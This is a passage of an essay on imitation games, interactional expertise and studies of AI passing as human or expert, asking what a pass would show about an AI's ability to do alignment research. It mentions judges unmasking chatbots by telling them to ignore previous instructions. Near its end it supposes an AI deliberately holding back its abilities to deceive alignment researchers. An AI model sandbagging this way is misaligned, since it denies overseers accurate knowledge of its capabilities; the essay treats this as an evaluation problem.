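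The colour study is good evidence that talk can teach people to reason about new cases as well as to repeat what they've heard. It is weaker evidence about professions, because everybody talks about colour, an ordinary sighted person needs little expertise to explain why stop signs are red, and nobody in the study was trying to fool a specialist.

### Sums and referees

The Physics World reviewer of Collins and Evans's book *Rethinking Expertise* objected to the ban on mathematical questions in Collins's game. Collins and Evans defended the ban by comparing the game with physicists' ordinary dealings with one another. They argued that physicists aren't doing experiments or mathematics when they attend meetings, referee papers or judge grant proposals. Collins and Evans added that many physicists don't need mathematics at all.

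The reviewer found this so unlikely that they asked an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who said mathematics was central to his work. The reviewer suspected Collins and Evans had misunderstood how theory relates to the rest of physics. Experimenters may leave detailed theoretical calculations to theorists, but they still use a lot of mathematics. Sociologists who study interactions may also overrate their importance, and see little of interest in a scientist reading, thinking, analysing data or trying to get equipment to work.

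The defence is reasonable if the game is meant to test whether someone could take part competently in a meeting. It does not protect the strong interactional hypothesis, which covers any test conducted in language alone. A judge can type a mathematical problem and a respondent can type the solution. If that counts as language, Collins would have failed. If it counts as practice, then a typed game can test some of a field's practice, including most of the work in a field like theoretical physics, and the organisers chose to leave it out.

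The reviewer's other example was refereeing, which Collins and Evans think relies on interactional expertise. The reviewer would sooner trust a professional physicist from another speciality to referee than a sociologist who could pass the imitation game, because the physicist has done physics and has general skills in mathematics, instruments and data. Collins and Evans call this referred expertise, meaning experience from one field applied in another. The reviewer thought they had barely developed the idea, and that they would have to treat referred expertise as worthless to deny scientists any special authority outside their own specialities.

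Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited II*, accept that a high-energy physicist, for example, can bring technical knowledge to gravitational-wave physics, but only after gaining at least interactional expertise in the new field. The astronomers' poor marks in Collins's 2015 game give this some support. But the game involved answering eight questions, while a referee has to find out what is wrong with a paper. If the mistake is in a calculation, Collins has no chance of finding it. He might do better with a paper whose calculations are correct but whose method the specialists gave up on years ago.

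It may also be unclear which specialists a referee should sound like. A review of the same book in American Scientist argues that Collins and Evans's scheme works when one speciality is obviously the relevant one, and less well when several compete over a problem.

### Can a fluent outsider contribute?

Collins told Physics World in another article that the physicists he had studied "are never going to give me a job", but he might still have been of some use to them. Cases like this show why Goddiksen (2014), in *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise*, finds the distinction between the two kinds of expertise useful but inconsistent and needlessly vague.

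Goddiksen asks whether an outsider who chats with some physicists and makes a suggestion that helps them solve a problem is a contributory expert. A chemist or a master's student can also be useful in a physics laboratory without being a competent physics researcher. Goddiksen considers whether a contributory expert might be someone whose work can advance the field, or someone whose work would earn co-authorship of a scientific paper.

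Reyes-Galindo and Duarte (2015), in *Bringing tacit knowledge back to contributory and interactional expertise*, reject the first because philosophers have never agreed on what scientific progress is. They prefer the second, and Duarte's research on scientists who study ancient climates bears on it. Technicians in that field wash sediment cores and prepare samples for measurement, which they can do without understanding the theory, and they don't become authors. The people who interpret the results do become authors, and they have to speak the field's language. So hands-on work is not enough to earn authorship there. This doesn't show that fluency is enough, because the people who become authors also produce a publishable interpretation.

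Goddiksen also suggests that passing an imitation game might be a separate skill, "imitational expertise". A pretender only has to give the answers an expert would give. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte reply that an interactional expert by definition shares the specialists' meanings. That definition clarifies how Collins and Evans use the term, but it can't show that everyone who gives the right answers has interactional expertise.

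Collins and Evans think Collins would be more likely than a half-trained graduate student to spot a problem that matters to gravitational-wave physicists, though perhaps not to solve it. This is plausible, because students learn to solve textbook exercises long before they find out what their seniors are worried about. But the two support the claim with a remark by Collins rather than a test. His record is also mixed. He corrected Sanders about the beam tube, but when he tried to work out some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis for himself, he got into another heated argument with the physicists. He and Evans now call the attempt futile and perhaps misguided.

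Collins and colleagues admit that they still can't say exactly where interactional expertise ends and contributory expertise begins. Peer reviewers and committee members work mainly through interactional expertise, yet they plainly contribute to science. Managers and coaches are just as hard to classify, since they get better at their jobs with practice. People can also contribute without understanding the field. Someone who solves a set of equations for scientists may have no idea what they are for.

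They can imagine a fluent outsider contributing usefully to a committee on the future of a field, but they wouldn't usually give that person the power to decide. When Collins argued with Barish about noise, Barish had to build the detectors and take responsibility if they didn't work, whereas nothing depended on what Collins thought. This would be a reason to leave the decision to Barish even if Collins had won the argument.

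### Why the strong hypothesis is hard to test

Collins and Evans say that in a fair test of the strong interactional hypothesis, researchers must show that a pretender who fails had every opportunity to learn from talk, and that one who passes learned only from talk. Hardly anyone meets both requirements, because most people who spend long enough with specialists also see the equipment and perhaps handle some of it. People who have been blind or severely disabled from birth come closest, but their conditions may have affected the early development of their brains. Collins and Evans now think the hypothesis needs modifying to allow for this.

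The street-crossing experiment, in which sighted judges identified the blind people posing as sighted more often than chance, shows how hard the hypothesis is to refute. A defender could blame the lack of questions, or say that sighted people don't talk much about how they cross roads. Either might be true. But if a defender can always blame a failure on too little talk, or the wrong sort, the hypothesis is no longer open to refutation, which was supposed to make it a bold conjecture. Collins says that neither his experiments nor his arguments have proved it. He wants to shift the burden of proof onto people who assume that only experience brings understanding.

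Collins has probably shown that people can understand some things they have never done or perceived. The colour study and the blind tennis expert are hard to reconcile with the opposite view, and so is any large project whose specialists rely on work they can't do themselves. It is much less likely that a fluent outsider could answer every question a physicist might type, because some would require calculations. Even if the strong hypothesis were true, a pretender who fooled every judge might still be useless in the laboratory. Collins has never claimed that people can learn to do the work through talk.

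## How much does a pass prove?

A pass is good evidence that someone can do research only if people who can't do research rarely pass. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance that someone who can do research passes ÷ chance that someone who can only talk about it passes

Multiplying the odds before the game by this ratio gives the odds after a pass. Suppose that before the game, an organiser thinks a respondent is equally likely to be able or unable to do research, and that practitioners pass 90% of the time. If 5% of non-practitioners pass, the ratio is 18, and a pass raises the probability that the respondent can do research from 50% to about 95%. If 80% of non-practitioners pass, the ratio is 1.125, and the same performance raises it to only about 53%.

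The table extends the invented example and adds what a failure would do.

| Non-practitioners who pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability of research ability after a pass | Probability of research ability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 95% | 10% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 64% | 17% |
| 80% | 1.125 | 53% | 33% |
| 90% | 1 | 50% | 50% |

The organiser's confidence before the test matters too. An organiser who was 10% confident that the candidate had the expertise would be about 67% confident after a pass if 5% of non-practitioners pass, and about 11% confident if 80% do.

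The organiser could try to make up for a weak ratio by repeating the game. With a ratio of 1.125, it would take 25 passes in a row to raise confidence from 50% to 95%, and a practitioner who passes 90% of games would manage that only about 7% of the time. These figures also hold only if the games are independent, but a fluent talker who passed once will probably pass again for the same reasons.

The pass rate for human non-practitioners is probably low. Collins spent about a decade at conferences and dinners before he passed as a gravitational-wave physicist, and hardly anyone spends that long on a field without joining it. So when a stranger talks convincingly about detector noise, physicists can reasonably assume that the stranger works on detectors, based on both the talk and what they know about how people learn to talk that way. The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* similarly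 argues that people accept any human being as a thinker on sight, and learn from a conversation only how well that person thinks.

An AI can learn how a field's experts talk from their texts, without spending years in their company. Its developers train it on writing from many fields at once, whether or not it ends up able to do the work in any of them. Nobody knows how often an AI that can't do alignment research would pass as a researcher, but the years a person needs to learn to talk like one are no longer a reason to expect this to be rare.

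### When good writing became cheap

Something like this has already happened in the market for coding work on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs, such as designing a website, and freelancers reply with a price and a short written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that before language models came into wide use, employers liked proposals that addressed the details of the job. One standard deviation more tailoring improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as a $26 price cut, when prices ranged from $30 to $250.

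The employers were right to care about tailoring, because workers who wrote better-tailored proposals were more likely to complete the job. Galdin and Silbert explain this with the economist Michael Spence's signaling theory. Tailoring a proposal takes effort, and if able workers find it easier, they will do more of it.

In April 2023 the platform introduced a tool that wrote proposals automatically. After language models spread, employers would pay much less for tailoring, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker they hired would complete the job. Among proposals written with the tool, better tailoring was associated with less effort. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52% after the same platform introduced such a tool, and fell further among experienced employers.

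Employers turned to work histories instead. That may not have helped much, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that visible facts about workers, such as their reputation on the platform, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. When they simulated a market in which proposals revealed nothing, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

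In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 2.1 million preprints, which are papers that scientists post online before formal publication. They measured the complexity of the writing by sentence and word length. Among recent preprints that showed no sign of AI help, those with more complex writing were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but the relationship reversed among those that did show signs of AI help. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference followed the same pattern.

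Kusumegi and colleagues had to guess from the abstracts which authors had used AI, and they can't show that AI caused the change. Their data also end in June 2024, so they cover only models much weaker than today's.

A judge in an imitation game has two advantages over the employers and referees in these cases. The judge can ask follow-up questions, whereas they read only a finished text. Also, the freelancers used a machine's words but did the coding themselves, so employers could learn little about them from the text. An AI in the game would give its own answers, so the judge may learn more about what it can do.

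### Failing can reveal more than passing

If the strong interactional hypothesis is true, the most fluent outsiders would pass as often as practitioners, so the ratio would be close to 1 for any test that uses only language, even with longer games and cleverer judges. If the hypothesis is false, some questions will give a higher ratio, probably including the mathematical questions that the organisers banned from Collins's game.

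A failure can still be informative, because practitioners are fluent too and would usually pass. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI is equally likely to be a capable researcher, a fluent talker who can't do research, or neither. Capable researchers and fluent talkers both pass 90% of the time, and a system that is neither passes 5% of the time. A single failure lowers the probability that the AI can do research from 33% to 9%. A single pass raises it from 33% to 49%, and further passes can't raise it above 50%, because fluent talkers pass as often as capable researchers.

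This assumes that an AI that can do research would also talk like a researcher, which is safer to assume about people. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), pointed out that judges may be too good at telling machines from humans, and reject an intelligent machine because of its "machinish" style. Turing's sample dialogue shows how this could happen. His machine takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764, and is off by 100. A machine that gave the right answer immediately would be better at arithmetic but much easier to identify as a machine.

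An AI might fail the test because it replies too quickly or has read more papers than any human could, so the organisers need to look at the judges' reasons. A failure is evidence against the AI's research ability if a judge caught it misunderstanding an experiment, but it tells them very little if the judge just recognised its prose style.

### Nine judges are too few

The New Atlantis criticizes Turing for not specifying how many judges a machine must convince, how qualified they should be, or how often it must succeed. The number of judges matters because people tend to say "the judges could not tell" whenever the judges' score isn't significantly better than guessing. In a small game, judges who can tell the difference can easily get a score like that.

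Suppose nine judges, the number who read Collins's answers, must each pick the real practitioner from two respondents. By the usual convention, their score is statistically significant if guessing would do as well less than 5% of the time. Nine guessers would get seven or more right about 9% of the time and eight or more about 2%, so the judges need at least eight correct picks to reach significance.

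Now suppose that each judge really has a 70% chance of being right, which is the figure in Turing's prediction. The chance that at least eight of them are right is:

9 × 0.7⁸ × 0.3 + 0.7⁹ ≈ 0.20

So the organisers would find no significant difference about four times in five, even though the judges were much better than guessing. If the judges were right 90% of the time, the organisers would still find no significant difference in more than a fifth of such games.

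Organisers who want to claim a pass have to turn the test round. They should choose a margin, such as 60% accuracy, and check whether the judges did too badly for their true accuracy to be that high. Suppose they accept a 5% risk of declaring a pass when the judges' true accuracy is 60%, and want an 80% chance of declaring one when the judges really are guessing. The number of judgements they need is roughly:

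n = [(1.645 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5)) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 150

With 150 judgements, experimenters could declare a pass if the judges got 79 or fewer right. Ruling out 70% accuracy would take about 35 judgements, but ruling out 55% would take more than 600.

The judgements also have to be independent, which they weren't in the games with blind players. A judge who has noticed a giveaway will probably be right every time. If ten judges give 15 verdicts each, even a modest correlation of 0.1 between verdicts from the same judge would make the 150 verdicts worth only about 63 independent ones. Showing one transcript to 150 different judges wouldn't solve the problem either, since the AI might have been lucky with the questions in that transcript.

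The quality of the human respondent's answers also affects the result. Arsal and colleagues point out that when judges compare two answers side by side, a poor answer from the non-pretender makes the pretender harder to spot. An AI could therefore pass because it sounded about as good as a tired researcher who gave short, hurried answers.

A large, careful game would make the organisers much more confident that judges can't tell the AI from a colleague in conversation, but they still wouldn't know how many such systems can do the work.

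### A machine with every answer stored

Philosophers argued about what could produce a good conversation long before language models existed. Block imagined a team of programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and keep the ones in which one side's replies are sensible. To make the replies convincing, they might write what his Aunt Bertha would say.

When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that sentence and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on for the rest of the hour. It would answer everything sensibly only by looking things up. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that any intelligence in its answers belongs to the programmers. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the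 system produces it. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, rejects this, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

The obvious objection is that nobody could build such a machine. Block roughly estimates that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be conceivable, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample would refute it.

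Anyone deciding whether to trust an actual AI can ignore machines that nobody could build. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber grants in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) that Block's machine is conceivable, and asks how long a physically possible version could keep talking. The judge can type anything, so every extra word multiplies the number of conversations the machine must store.

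Shieber generously assumes that the whole universe could store 10²⁰⁰ bits. English carries about one bit of information per character, so a machine the size of the universe would run out of stored replies after about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say at normal speed. With 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the machine would still run out after about 800 words.

Block suggested that the machine's tapes might fit into something the size of a human head if matter were infinitely divisible. Shieber answers that physics limits how much information a region of space can hold, however finely its matter can be divided.

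Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, later cut the estimate further. A bigger store holds more replies but takes longer to search, because no signal can travel faster than light. Shieber calculates that a memorising machine could pass a test of at most about 27 seconds. With a store one mile in radius, holding a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, it could pass only a test of less than six seconds.

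### What kind of ability a conversation proves

A judge who has ruled out stored replies has still asked only a tiny fraction of the possible questions. Shieber compares this to throwing darts randomly at a black board with a red patch of unknown size. If three out of four darts hit red, the patch might still be small, but if 75 out of 100 do, it almost certainly covers more than half the board.

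The same reasoning applies to conversations. Suppose a respondent could cope with fewer than half of all possible conversations. The chance that it would nevertheless do well in at least 75% of k randomly chosen ones is less than

e^(−k/16)

This chance is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations, and about 1 in a billion billion billion for 1,000. Shieber therefore treats the Turing test as a kind of interactive proof, a method from computer science in which a checker keeps setting unpredictable challenges until a bluffer would almost certainly have failed one.

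The proof convinces only a judge who knows that the challenges were unpredictable. If the judge sticks to topics the system's developers prepared for, the transcript looks just as impressive but shows nothing about the system's general abilities. Shieber calls this a "cooked demo", and says that the only way to be sure a demonstration isn't cooked is to ask the questions oneself. An alignment researcher who only read that a company's AI had passed would have to trust the company's account of how it ran the game.

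The organisers must also make sure that the system isn't getting its answers from someone else. Block describes a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by playing each one's moves against the other. Shieber gives a six-line program that does the same with two Turing tests by sending each judge's messages to the other. Both judges would have an excellent conversation even though the program understood none of it.

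A pass in a long and honest game is therefore very strong evidence of a general capacity to give sensible replies to any typed message, where "sensible" means good enough to satisfy the judge. If the judges were alignment researchers, the AI would have shown that it could discuss alignment as a colleague would, including objections that nobody had put to it before. Shieber is cautious even about intelligence. He says he has answered Block's argument against the Turing test, but that some other argument might still succeed.

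He also says that some philosophers treat intelligence like a cold, which has a hidden cause and can be faked by coughing, while others treat it like fluency in Italian. Nobody can fake an hour of perfect Italian, because anyone who speaks it that well is fluent. Interactional expertise is much more like Italian than like a cold, so a pass comes close to proving it. A pass is weaker evidence of research ability, because a person can talk very well about an experiment and be unable to run it.

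Shieber's statistics can't establish how well a system would do on research projects. An imitation game samples from possible conversations, so its results can only be used to estimate how often the system would pass in other conversations. A system that passes more often may well do better on research projects too, since anyone who can explain why an experiment would fail has a useful skill for planning experiments. But nobody can work out how strong that connection is from the conversations alone.

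Mistakes also matter more in research than in conversation. A respondent who answers 95% of questions well would be an impressive colleague to talk to. But if a project has 50 steps that depend on one another, and the researcher gets each one right 95% of the time without noticing the mistakes, the project has only about an 8% chance of being free of errors.

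## Do AI systems already pass as experts?

In *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (2003), the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum proposed a version of Turing's test that would measure expertise. Since 1965 he had been building expert systems, programs that rivalled the best human specialists at narrow tasks. They would all have failed Turing's test because they could do nothing outside their speciality.

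In Feigenbaum's test, the organisers choose three fields of science, engineering or medicine, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. In each field, a member of the US National Academies questions two hidden respondents, a fellow member from the same field and a computer. The judge can set problems and ask for explanations and theories, "as one might do with a colleague". The organisers may restrict the conversation to the field's jargon, so that the computer doesn't fail on ordinary English. The computer passes if the judge in at least one of the three fields can't reliably tell it from the human expert.

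This test is harder than Collins's game because the judges can set problems, whereas the organisers of Collins's game banned mathematical questions. A computer that passed would have shown that it could do some of the field's work, or at least the part that can be done in a typed conversation. Requiring a pass in only one field out of three is a lenient standard for a claim about general intelligence, but that doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know about alignment research.

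Researchers have since run many experiments in which people try to tell AI from humans. Most of them either use judges who aren't specialists or have specialists read a finished text without asking any questions. Depending on the experiment, judges decide whether a respondent is human, whether it is an expert, or whether its answers are correct. People often treat success at one of these as success at the others, even though a respondent can seem human while knowing nothing about the subject, or answer correctly while obviously being a chatbot.

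### Passing as human

The best-known results come from Jones and Bergen, two cognitive scientists at UC San Diego. In their public online game, GPT-4 passed 49.7% of the time with its best prompt, while real people passed 66% of the time (*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, 2023). In a later study, judges who talked to one respondent at a time took GPT-4 for a human in 54% of conversations and real people for human in 67% (*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, 2024).

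Jones and Bergen (2025) then used Turing's three-player version in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They recruited 284 students and paid online participants, who typed to a person and an AI side by side for up to five minutes. Judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human in 73% of its games. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in only 23%, so they could usually spot a weak machine. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, the pair also replicated the study with 15-minute conversations.

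GPT-4.5 did this well only when Jones and Bergen instructed it to play a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who doesn't know much about the world and usually replies in fewer than five words. Without these instructions, judges picked it as the human in 36% of games. Most judges made small talk, and only 12% of games included any test of knowledge or reasoning. When judges decided that a respondent was human because it didn't know something, they were more likely than usual to be right.

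A game like this rewards ignorance, so it can't measure expertise. An alignment researcher who asked the AI playing the 19-year-old about training methods would catch it immediately, if only because it would have to pretend it had never heard of them.

Judges were most accurate when they wrote something bizarre to see how the respondent would react, or used a standard trick such as telling it to ignore its previous instructions. Neither method requires knowledge of any subject. Alignment researchers' familiarity with these tricks may not help them much, because people who did research with language models were no better at the 2025 game than anyone else. In the 2023 game, though, people who knew more about language models caught them more often.

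### Passing as Daniel Dennett

An experiment from 2023 came closer to testing expertise. A group of philosophers trained GPT-3 further on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, then put ten questions to both the model and Dennett. For each question, experts on Dennett's work saw his answer alongside four from the model and tried to pick his. The experts were right 51% of the time and readers of philosophy blogs 48%, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Ordinary participants were close to chance at telling the model's answers from those of a human philosopher.

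GPT-3 did not pass, since the experts did far better than chance. But they were wrong about half the time, even though they knew Dennett's work well, and for two of the ten questions they chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. They did hardly any better than the blog readers, so their extra knowledge of Dennett seems to have helped little. GPT-3 was very weak by today's standards, and nobody would have trusted it to write Dennett's next book. It must therefore be much easier to sound like Dennett for a few paragraphs than to do philosophy as well as he did.

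In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to imitate Wellyanto himself. The system drew on a personality test, a short autobiography and 434,085 messages from about ten years of his private conversations. The judges were friends and colleagues who had known him for 2 to 13 years. They didn't know that an AI was taking part, and they chatted for up to ten minutes about problems such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper.

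In ten games, the judge had to choose between the AI and another friend pretending to be Wellyanto, and chose the AI in seven. In another 20, the judge had to choose between the AI and the real Wellyanto, and chose Wellyanto in 13. Neither result is statistically distinguishable from guessing, and with so few games only a very large effect would have been detectable.

Judges may also be bad at identifying anyone in this game. When Wellyanto and colleagues ran it with groups of human friends and no AI, judges identified the right person in only 17 of 30 games. The rules banned personal questions that would have given the person away, and people probably don't reveal much about themselves while discussing an elephant. If friends can barely recognise each other under these rules, doing as well as a friend isn't much of an achievement for an AI.

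The judges' comments are more informative than the scores. The AI overdid Wellyanto's style, with too many emojis and "Yo bruh" three times in the same format. When a friend called it incompetent, it didn't push back, though the real Wellyanto would have. It also missed a reference to New Orleans, where he and a friend had been to a bachelor party. It imitated his habits of speech better than his responses to particular remarks. An alignment researcher could test an AI for the same weakness by making an unreasonable claim about an experiment and seeing whether it objects.

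### Models that judge each other

Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, took humans out of the game. One model, B, questions a hidden respondent, which is either another copy of B or a different model, A, with instructions to imitate B. Model A passes if

Pr(B guesses correctly) ≤ ½ + ε

where ε is a small margin, like the one that organisers of a human game would need to set before claiming a pass.

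Mitropolsky and colleagues ran 2,160 of these games with nine models, all but one released between December 2025 and early March 2026. Each model's score was the average of its success at fooling others and its success at catching them. The scores ranked the models in almost the same order as a leading index of benchmark results, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at the top and the small Ministral 8B at the bottom. The researchers take this as new evidence in the old debate over whether Turing test performance reflects real capability.

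The evidence is weaker for an AI that poses as a researcher, because such an AI only has to fool people. On fooling alone, GPT-5.4 came first with 91%. DeepSeek V3.2 came second with 75%, just ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro with 73%, even though DeepSeek was only sixth on the benchmark index. The close match with the benchmarks therefore depends partly on how well the models judged. GPT-5.4 judged correctly just 55% of the time, so a model can be excellent at imitation without being good at spotting it.

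Some judges did much better when they could ask more questions. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 40% of games against Gemini when it could ask only one question, and in 90% when it could ask three or more. Ministral 8B did no better against Gemini when it asked more. A longer game with alignment researchers as judges should make a pass more impressive, if they know what to ask.

### What specialists can tell

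Experiments with human specialists are more relevant, and their results vary widely. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026) started with eight research projects that human experts had devised. For each project, a graduate student or postdoc who worked on the topic wrote a one-page plan, and ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek models from mid-2025 each wrote one too. Four faculty members or senior postdocs then read all 32 plans and judged whether a human or an AI had written each one. They were correct about three-quarters of the time, with individual scores ranging from 59% to 88%.

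Doctors who read answers to real radiation oncology questions did about as well, according to *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*. Eight urologists did much worse in *Confidence without consensus?*, which used more recent models. They read 60 abstracts, four for each of 15 published studies, and tried to identify the ones humans had written. In *Assessment of Large Language Model Performance*, graders could hardly tell medical students' written answers from Microsoft Copilot's. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of many such experiments, includes one in which 63 university lecturers did slightly better than chance with extracts of academic writing.

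The sensitivity measure d′ makes these results easier to compare. The physicists accepted 72% of the human plans as human and wrongly accepted 21% of the AI plans, which gives

d′ = z(0.72) − z(0.21) ≈ 1.4

The table applies the same calculation to the other experiments. The figures are approximate because each one pools all the judgements in an experiment.

| Judges | What they read | Human texts recognised | AI texts recognised | d′ |
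|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicists | One-page research plans | 72% | 79% | 1.4 |
| Doctors | Answers about radiation oncology | 78% | 72% | 1.4 |
| University lecturers | Extracts of academic writing | 64% | 57% | 0.5 |
| Urologists | Abstracts of urology studies | 62% | 49% | 0.3 |
| Medical school graders | Answers to essay questions | 56% | 45% | 0.0 |

The physicists and the radiation oncology doctors did better at this than the blind judges, who had a d′ of 0.94 when they tried to spot sighted people's accounts of crossing a street. The urologists and medical school graders were close to guessing.

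Some of these tests have little to do with expertise. The four abstracts of each urology study all described the same research, which humans had done, so the AI supplied only the wording. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* reports an experiment in which eight spine surgeons could not tell AI-written personal statements from human ones, but an applicant's statement about wanting to be a surgeon contains very little surgical knowledge.

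Another experiment in that review is harder to dismiss, because a therapist needs some judgement to give good advice, even in a newspaper column. In it, 45 licensed psychologists and psychotherapists read advice on mental-health questions that people had sent to newspapers, and they couldn't tell the experts' advice from the AI's. People with no special training had similar trouble in *When ELIZA meets therapists*, recognising therapists' replies 56% of the time and ChatGPT's 51%.

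In *The Perfection Paradox* (2026), 16 expert software designers reviewed designs for an API, the rules one program follows to send requests to another. Only three identified the AI's design, and the other 13 thought a human had made it.

AI systems, then, sometimes pass as specialists in short written work. But all these judges read finished documents, whereas Feigenbaum's judge could follow up a plausible answer with a harder question. The psychotherapists, for example, couldn't describe how the patient had reacted to the advice and ask what to try next.

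### Judged human, or judged good?

Liu and colleagues also asked the physicists to score the plans on qualities such as how well the methods suited the goal and whether the timetable was realistic. The human plans averaged 3.52 out of 5 and the AI plans 3.51. The AI systems mostly failed to pass as human, but their plans scored about as well as those of the young scientists who worked on the research.

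A model can also give answers about as safe as experts' and still fail an imitation game. In the radiation oncology experiment, a reviewer considered 16% of the model's answers potentially harmful, compared with 13% of the clinicians', a difference small enough to be chance. But the doctors usually knew which answers came from a machine, so the model would have lost an imitation game.

The physicists' scores have important limits. Human experts supplied each project's title, background and goal, so the AI systems didn't have to find a question worth asking, which is a large part of research. Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores show only what experienced physicists thought of them. Liu and colleagues also had two AI reviewers, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, score the same 32 plans, and both rated the AI plans about one point higher than the human ones. Both also identified the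 source of every plan correctly, so they could easily recognise the AI style and may have preferred it.

A test of correctness needs judges who know the answers. For *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models*, Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (2025) assembled 12 specialists in high-temperature superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance at temperatures much higher than physicists once thought possible. The specialists wrote 67 questions about the field and graded answers from six AI systems without knowing which system wrote each answer. This wasn't an imitation game, because there were no human answers and the specialists knew they were grading machines. Collins has similarly questioned language models about gravitational waves.

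In *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions*, Venugopalan and Kim (2026) report that the two best systems drew their answers from a library of 1,726 papers and reviews selected with the specialists' help. Systems that relied on the open web tended to mix established theories with highly speculative ones. The six systems often failed to notice that later work had disproved a hypothesis, and they missed relevant papers worded differently from the question.

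Even the best answers could leave out a lot. One question was about the evidence that a quantum critical point, a kind of phase change at absolute zero, explains how these materials behave. The specialists listed ten kinds of evidence that a full answer should mention, but the best systems mentioned only a few.

A newcomer might find nothing wrong with such an answer. Each statement could be true and well written, and only a reader who knew the field would notice what was missing or out of date. These systems date from December 2024 and are now far behind the best models, so their scores are little evidence of what AI can do today. The scores do show that an answer can sound expert while containing mistakes that matter to experts.

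### What gives a machine away

Judges also catch AI systems for reasons unrelated to expertise. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, evaluators compared advice about medicines from doctors and a chatbot. The experts recognised all 70 of the chatbot's answers and the beginners recognised 69, so the task can't have required much knowledge of pharmacology. The evaluators probably recognised the chatbot's answers by their length, since its typical answer was 186 words long and the doctors' was 77.

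*Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays* also found that medical experts and humanities scholars could both identify ChatGPT's essays, and that style was an important clue for both groups. Organisers of an alignment game could use outsiders as a check. If philosophers and accountants spotted the AI as often as alignment researchers did, the researchers had probably just recognised a chatbot's style.

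Specialists don't agree on what these clues mean. Liu's physicists suspected AI when a plan looked "too clean", was very tightly structured or gave round numbers for how long each step would take. The software designers saw systematic consistency and thorough coverage of unusual cases as signs of an experienced human. Some physicists took a feature as a sign of a human while others took the same feature as a sign of AI. One physicist guessed "AI" because they had already picked two humans.

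The physicists were more likely to think a human had written a plan when it cited specific papers or used odd jargon such as "donuts" and "blobs". Some of these clues do reflect time spent in a field, since people learn to write "blobs" in a proposal by hearing colleagues say it. But a developer can tell a model to cite papers and use slang, just as Jones and Bergen told GPT-4.5 to leave out full stops.

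Developers can hide speed just as easily. Jones and Bergen delayed their models' messages by about 0.3 seconds per character to imitate typing. Wellyanto and colleagues set theirs to type at 40 words per minute. Six of the 20 friends said afterwards that they had suspected an AI, but none mentioned its timing.

Excess knowledge is harder to hide. Feigenbaum expected an "ultraintelligent" computer to fail his test because it would offer solutions and theories that no human had yet reached, so the judge would easily tell it from a human colleague. It could pass only by holding back its best ideas. If a system did this in an alignment game, the researchers would learn that it could play down its abilities well enough to deceive them, but they would miss the research they hoped it could do.

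## Can an AI pick up a field's unwritten knowledge from text?

Collins believes a person can learn a field's language by talking with its practitioners for years. He doubts that an AI can do the same by reading what they publish, because they write down only part of what they know and often leave out the newest part.

### From talk to text

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, trace how a new idea becomes scientific knowledge. It starts as talk (they include emails and texts) among a small group of specialists who know and trust one another. Most new ideas are useless and go no further. The rest gradually appear in papers, and the specialists come to agree about them. Developers train language models mainly on this written record, so the models should do well on settled science and badly on whatever specialists are still arguing about.

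The laser builders whom Collins studied early in his career passed on some knowledge without writing it down. The laser needed a capacitor about the size of a car battery. People who worked from a circuit diagram naturally put it on the bench, and their lasers failed. People who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down above the laser, which kept the connecting wire short. A long wire has too much inductance, meaning it resists sudden changes in current. Many builders didn't know this mattered, and written explanations came later.

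A language model that had only the early diagrams would probably have put the capacitor on the bench too. But Collins and Thorne suspect that whoever invented the upside-down mounting was thinking about inductance. If so, a model that was good enough at physics might also have worked it out without meeting anyone, because some unwritten knowledge can be inferred from what is written.

Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, argues that learning from the internet differs from growing up in a society. Children learn a language and a moral code at home, then more specialised things at school, and some later join a profession. Language models don't go through these stages, and people correct the models' behaviour afterwards.

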